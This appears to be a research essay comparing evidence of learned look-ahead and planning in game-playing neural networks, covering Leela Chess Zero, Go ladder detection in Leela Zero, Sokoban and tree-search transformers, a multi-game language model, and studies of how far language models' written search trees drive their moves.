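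This search is reusable in a narrow sense, because the same procedure works toward a different goal when the goal in the input changes. The network had to learn this because the goal varied from tree to tree in training, so building one fixed goal into the weights would not have worked. Leela's training always had the same goal, so its network had little need to keep the goal separate from the rest of its chess knowledge.

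The task also makes working backwards unusually easy. A node can have two children but only one parent, so climbing the tree never requires a choice between branches. In chess, many positions can lead to the same checkmate, and the opponent will try to avoid all of them. Even if T82 works backwards from a mate, which Jenner considered possible, it can't rely on this shortcut.

More computing time can't extend a single pass, but a transformer can write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) covers one-layer transformers that write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. All of Brinkmann and colleagues' trees had 16 nodes, so their accuracy figure shows that the procedure works on new trees of that size, but not whether it works on larger ones.

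### Reading ladders in Go

In Go, a ladder is a sequence in which the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones and the defender extends the group by one stone each time, forming a staircase across the board. If the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. A stone of the defender's color in its path, called a ladder breaker, lets the defender escape. Judging whether a ladder will work therefore seems to require looking many moves ahead.

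*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examined how Leela Zero handles ladders. Leela Zero is a Go program, separate from Leela Chess Zero, but its convolutional network also learned to predict the results of tree search. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a ladder breaker. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

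Activation patching traced most of this difference to a single channel. Replacing channel 118 in the first five of the network's 40 blocks accounted for 79.9% of the effect, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel. Information can travel only two points per block in each direction, and the channel responds to the breaker about as early as this limit allows.

That speed makes it unlikely that the network plays the ladder out internally. In Du's example, the breaker is at least seven points away, and a ladder takes four moves to advance one point diagonally, so the sequence would be more than 20 moves long. The result appears in the network after about four blocks. Channel 118 also looks almost the same when Du moves a stone so that there is no ladder. The channel seems to detect stones along a diagonal, and later blocks use this if a ladder is present. I'd call this a learned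 shortcut for the result of looking ahead, of the kind p.b. suspected in Leela's chess.

The network has a separate mechanism for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run, although the rules of Go are the same in all of them. It is also much worse at judging ladders that start out unusually short or long. Du attributes the problem with long ladders to their rarity in training, since players seldom play ladders out. If one network doesn't share a mechanism between two diagonals of the same board, you can't assume that it would share one between games.

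Leela Zero always plays to win, but its input shows which player receives 7.5 points of compensation for moving second. A commenter on Du's post recalled that people had tried setting this input to intermediate values, which changes the margin a player needs to win by. According to the commenter, the smaller networks often produced reasonable outputs, but some of the larger ones produced nonsense.

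### How Leela compares

| Network | Is the goal an input? | Does more computing time help? | Larger or altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Target positions are, but the aim is fixed | Yes | Solves some larger levels, but long routes fade |
| Tree paths | Yes | Fixed at 6 layers per pass | Solves new trees of the same size |
| Go ladders | No, apart from the compensation | Fixed at 40 blocks | Worse on unusual ladder lengths |
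| T82 | No | Fixed at 15 layers | Weak signs of look-ahead by the 7th move |

Of these networks, the tree transformer is most like T82. Both have a fixed number of layers and use attention to pass information from a later step to an earlier one, as L12H12 does in T82. But Brinkmann and colleagues can account for nearly everything their transformer does on short paths, while L12H12 matters mainly in certain kinds of tactic. The strongest evidence of comparing and revising plans comes from the Sokoban network, which can also keep working on a plan over several actions, whereas T82 has to start again in every position.

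The fixed number of layers isn't necessarily what stops T82 from doing the same, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that doesn't repeat its layers.

### One model for four games

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained one transformer on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and is built like a language model, but they trained it only on games written as text. Each input begins with a command that names the game. The model lists legal moves with their estimated chances of winning, which it learned from a strong engine for each game.

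The team also combined the model with Monte Carlo tree search. The ratings below use a separate scale for each game, with a basic search that plays random moves to the end set at 0:

| Player | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| With 100 simulations | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| With 500 simulations | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |

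(For Connect Four and Hex, the model-alone rating comes from a slightly weaker way of choosing moves, so the gain from search is probably a little smaller than it looks.)

The same external search algorithm improves play in all four games, so it is reusable. The model itself may not contain a comparable mechanism that all four games share. It could have learned separate knowledge for each game, with the opening command selecting which to use and little in common beyond reading and writing the text format.

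Schultz and colleagues' main results don't show whether skill in one game helped in another, which would require comparing the shared model with copies trained on one game each. The nearest comparison is with Ruoss and colleagues' network, which trained only on standard chess. The two are practically equal at chess, but the shared model is 70 points stronger at Chess960. Schultz and colleagues suggest that this may be because it trained on Chess960 directly, in which case the gap isn't evidence of transfer.

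They also trained the model to write out a search as text. The model lists promising moves, the replies to them and an estimated value for each resulting position, then chooses a move. In one chess position, it first preferred a move to d6, but after writing out the replies it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its chess rating rose as they let it write wider and deeper search trees.

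Researchers could test transfer fairly directly by training the model to write search trees only for chess, then having it write one for Hex, a game it can already play. If its Hex play improved, it would have learned something about searching that doesn't depend on chess.

### Search on the page

A model that writes out its search isn't limited by its number of layers, and researchers can read the search directly. But the written search might not determine the model's choice.

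*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models plan in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. The researchers collected 9,696 pieces of written reasoning from 14 language models and used another model to turn each one into a tree of the moves it considered. On average, the deepest line in a tree was 1.78 moves long, whereas earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 for human players. Models whose trees included more first moves won more often, but once the researchers accounted for this, depth made no measurable difference.

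They then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree. Let h(s) be a simple score for a position, based on how many pieces each side has in a row. The value of a position with further moves written below it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (best value among the next positions)

where "best" means best for whoever is about to move. If γ is 1, only the ends of the lines count, as in an ordinary search. If γ is 0, the deeper moves count for nothing. Suppose that a move leads to a position with a score of 0.6, but the model has written down a reply that leads to −0.5. With γ = 1 the move is worth −0.5, and with γ = 0 it is worth 0.6. The value of γ that best predicted the choices was close to 0 for every model.

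An experiment on three of the models supported the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues deleted all the reasoning about the chosen move, along with the final decision, and let the model choose again. The choice changed in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in no more than 4.5% of cases. Putting back the deeper lines too lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points.

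So the written reasoning did affect the choice, but its deeper lines hardly did. However, a paragraph about a first move may already contain a conclusion that the model drew from a deeper line. The results also come only from open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the best current systems.

T82 is almost the reverse case, because its look-ahead affects its moves but doesn't appear in its output. So a written search tree is neither necessary for look-ahead nor proof of it. Schultz and colleagues trained their model specifically on minimax trees, which may be why longer written searches improved its play.

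### The same operation, learned more than once

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and route-extending weights in four other Sokoban networks, each trained from a different random start. The networks share no learned weights, but they resemble one another because networks with the same design, trained on the same task, tend to arrive at the same solution.

T82 and the tree transformer could resemble each other for a similar reason. Linking a later step to an earlier one is useful in both tasks, so each network could have learned this independently. This makes look-ahead in a chess network less surprising, but it doesn't mean Leela's version would work on trees or in Sokoban.

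To look for a shared procedure, researchers would need a single network that looks ahead in two games. They could find the attention heads that carry information about future moves in chess, disable them, and measure how much worse the network plays the other game. If its choice of first move in that game also stopped depending on the moves that follow, while it still recognised legal moves and simple threats, the network would probably be using the same mechanism to look ahead in both games.
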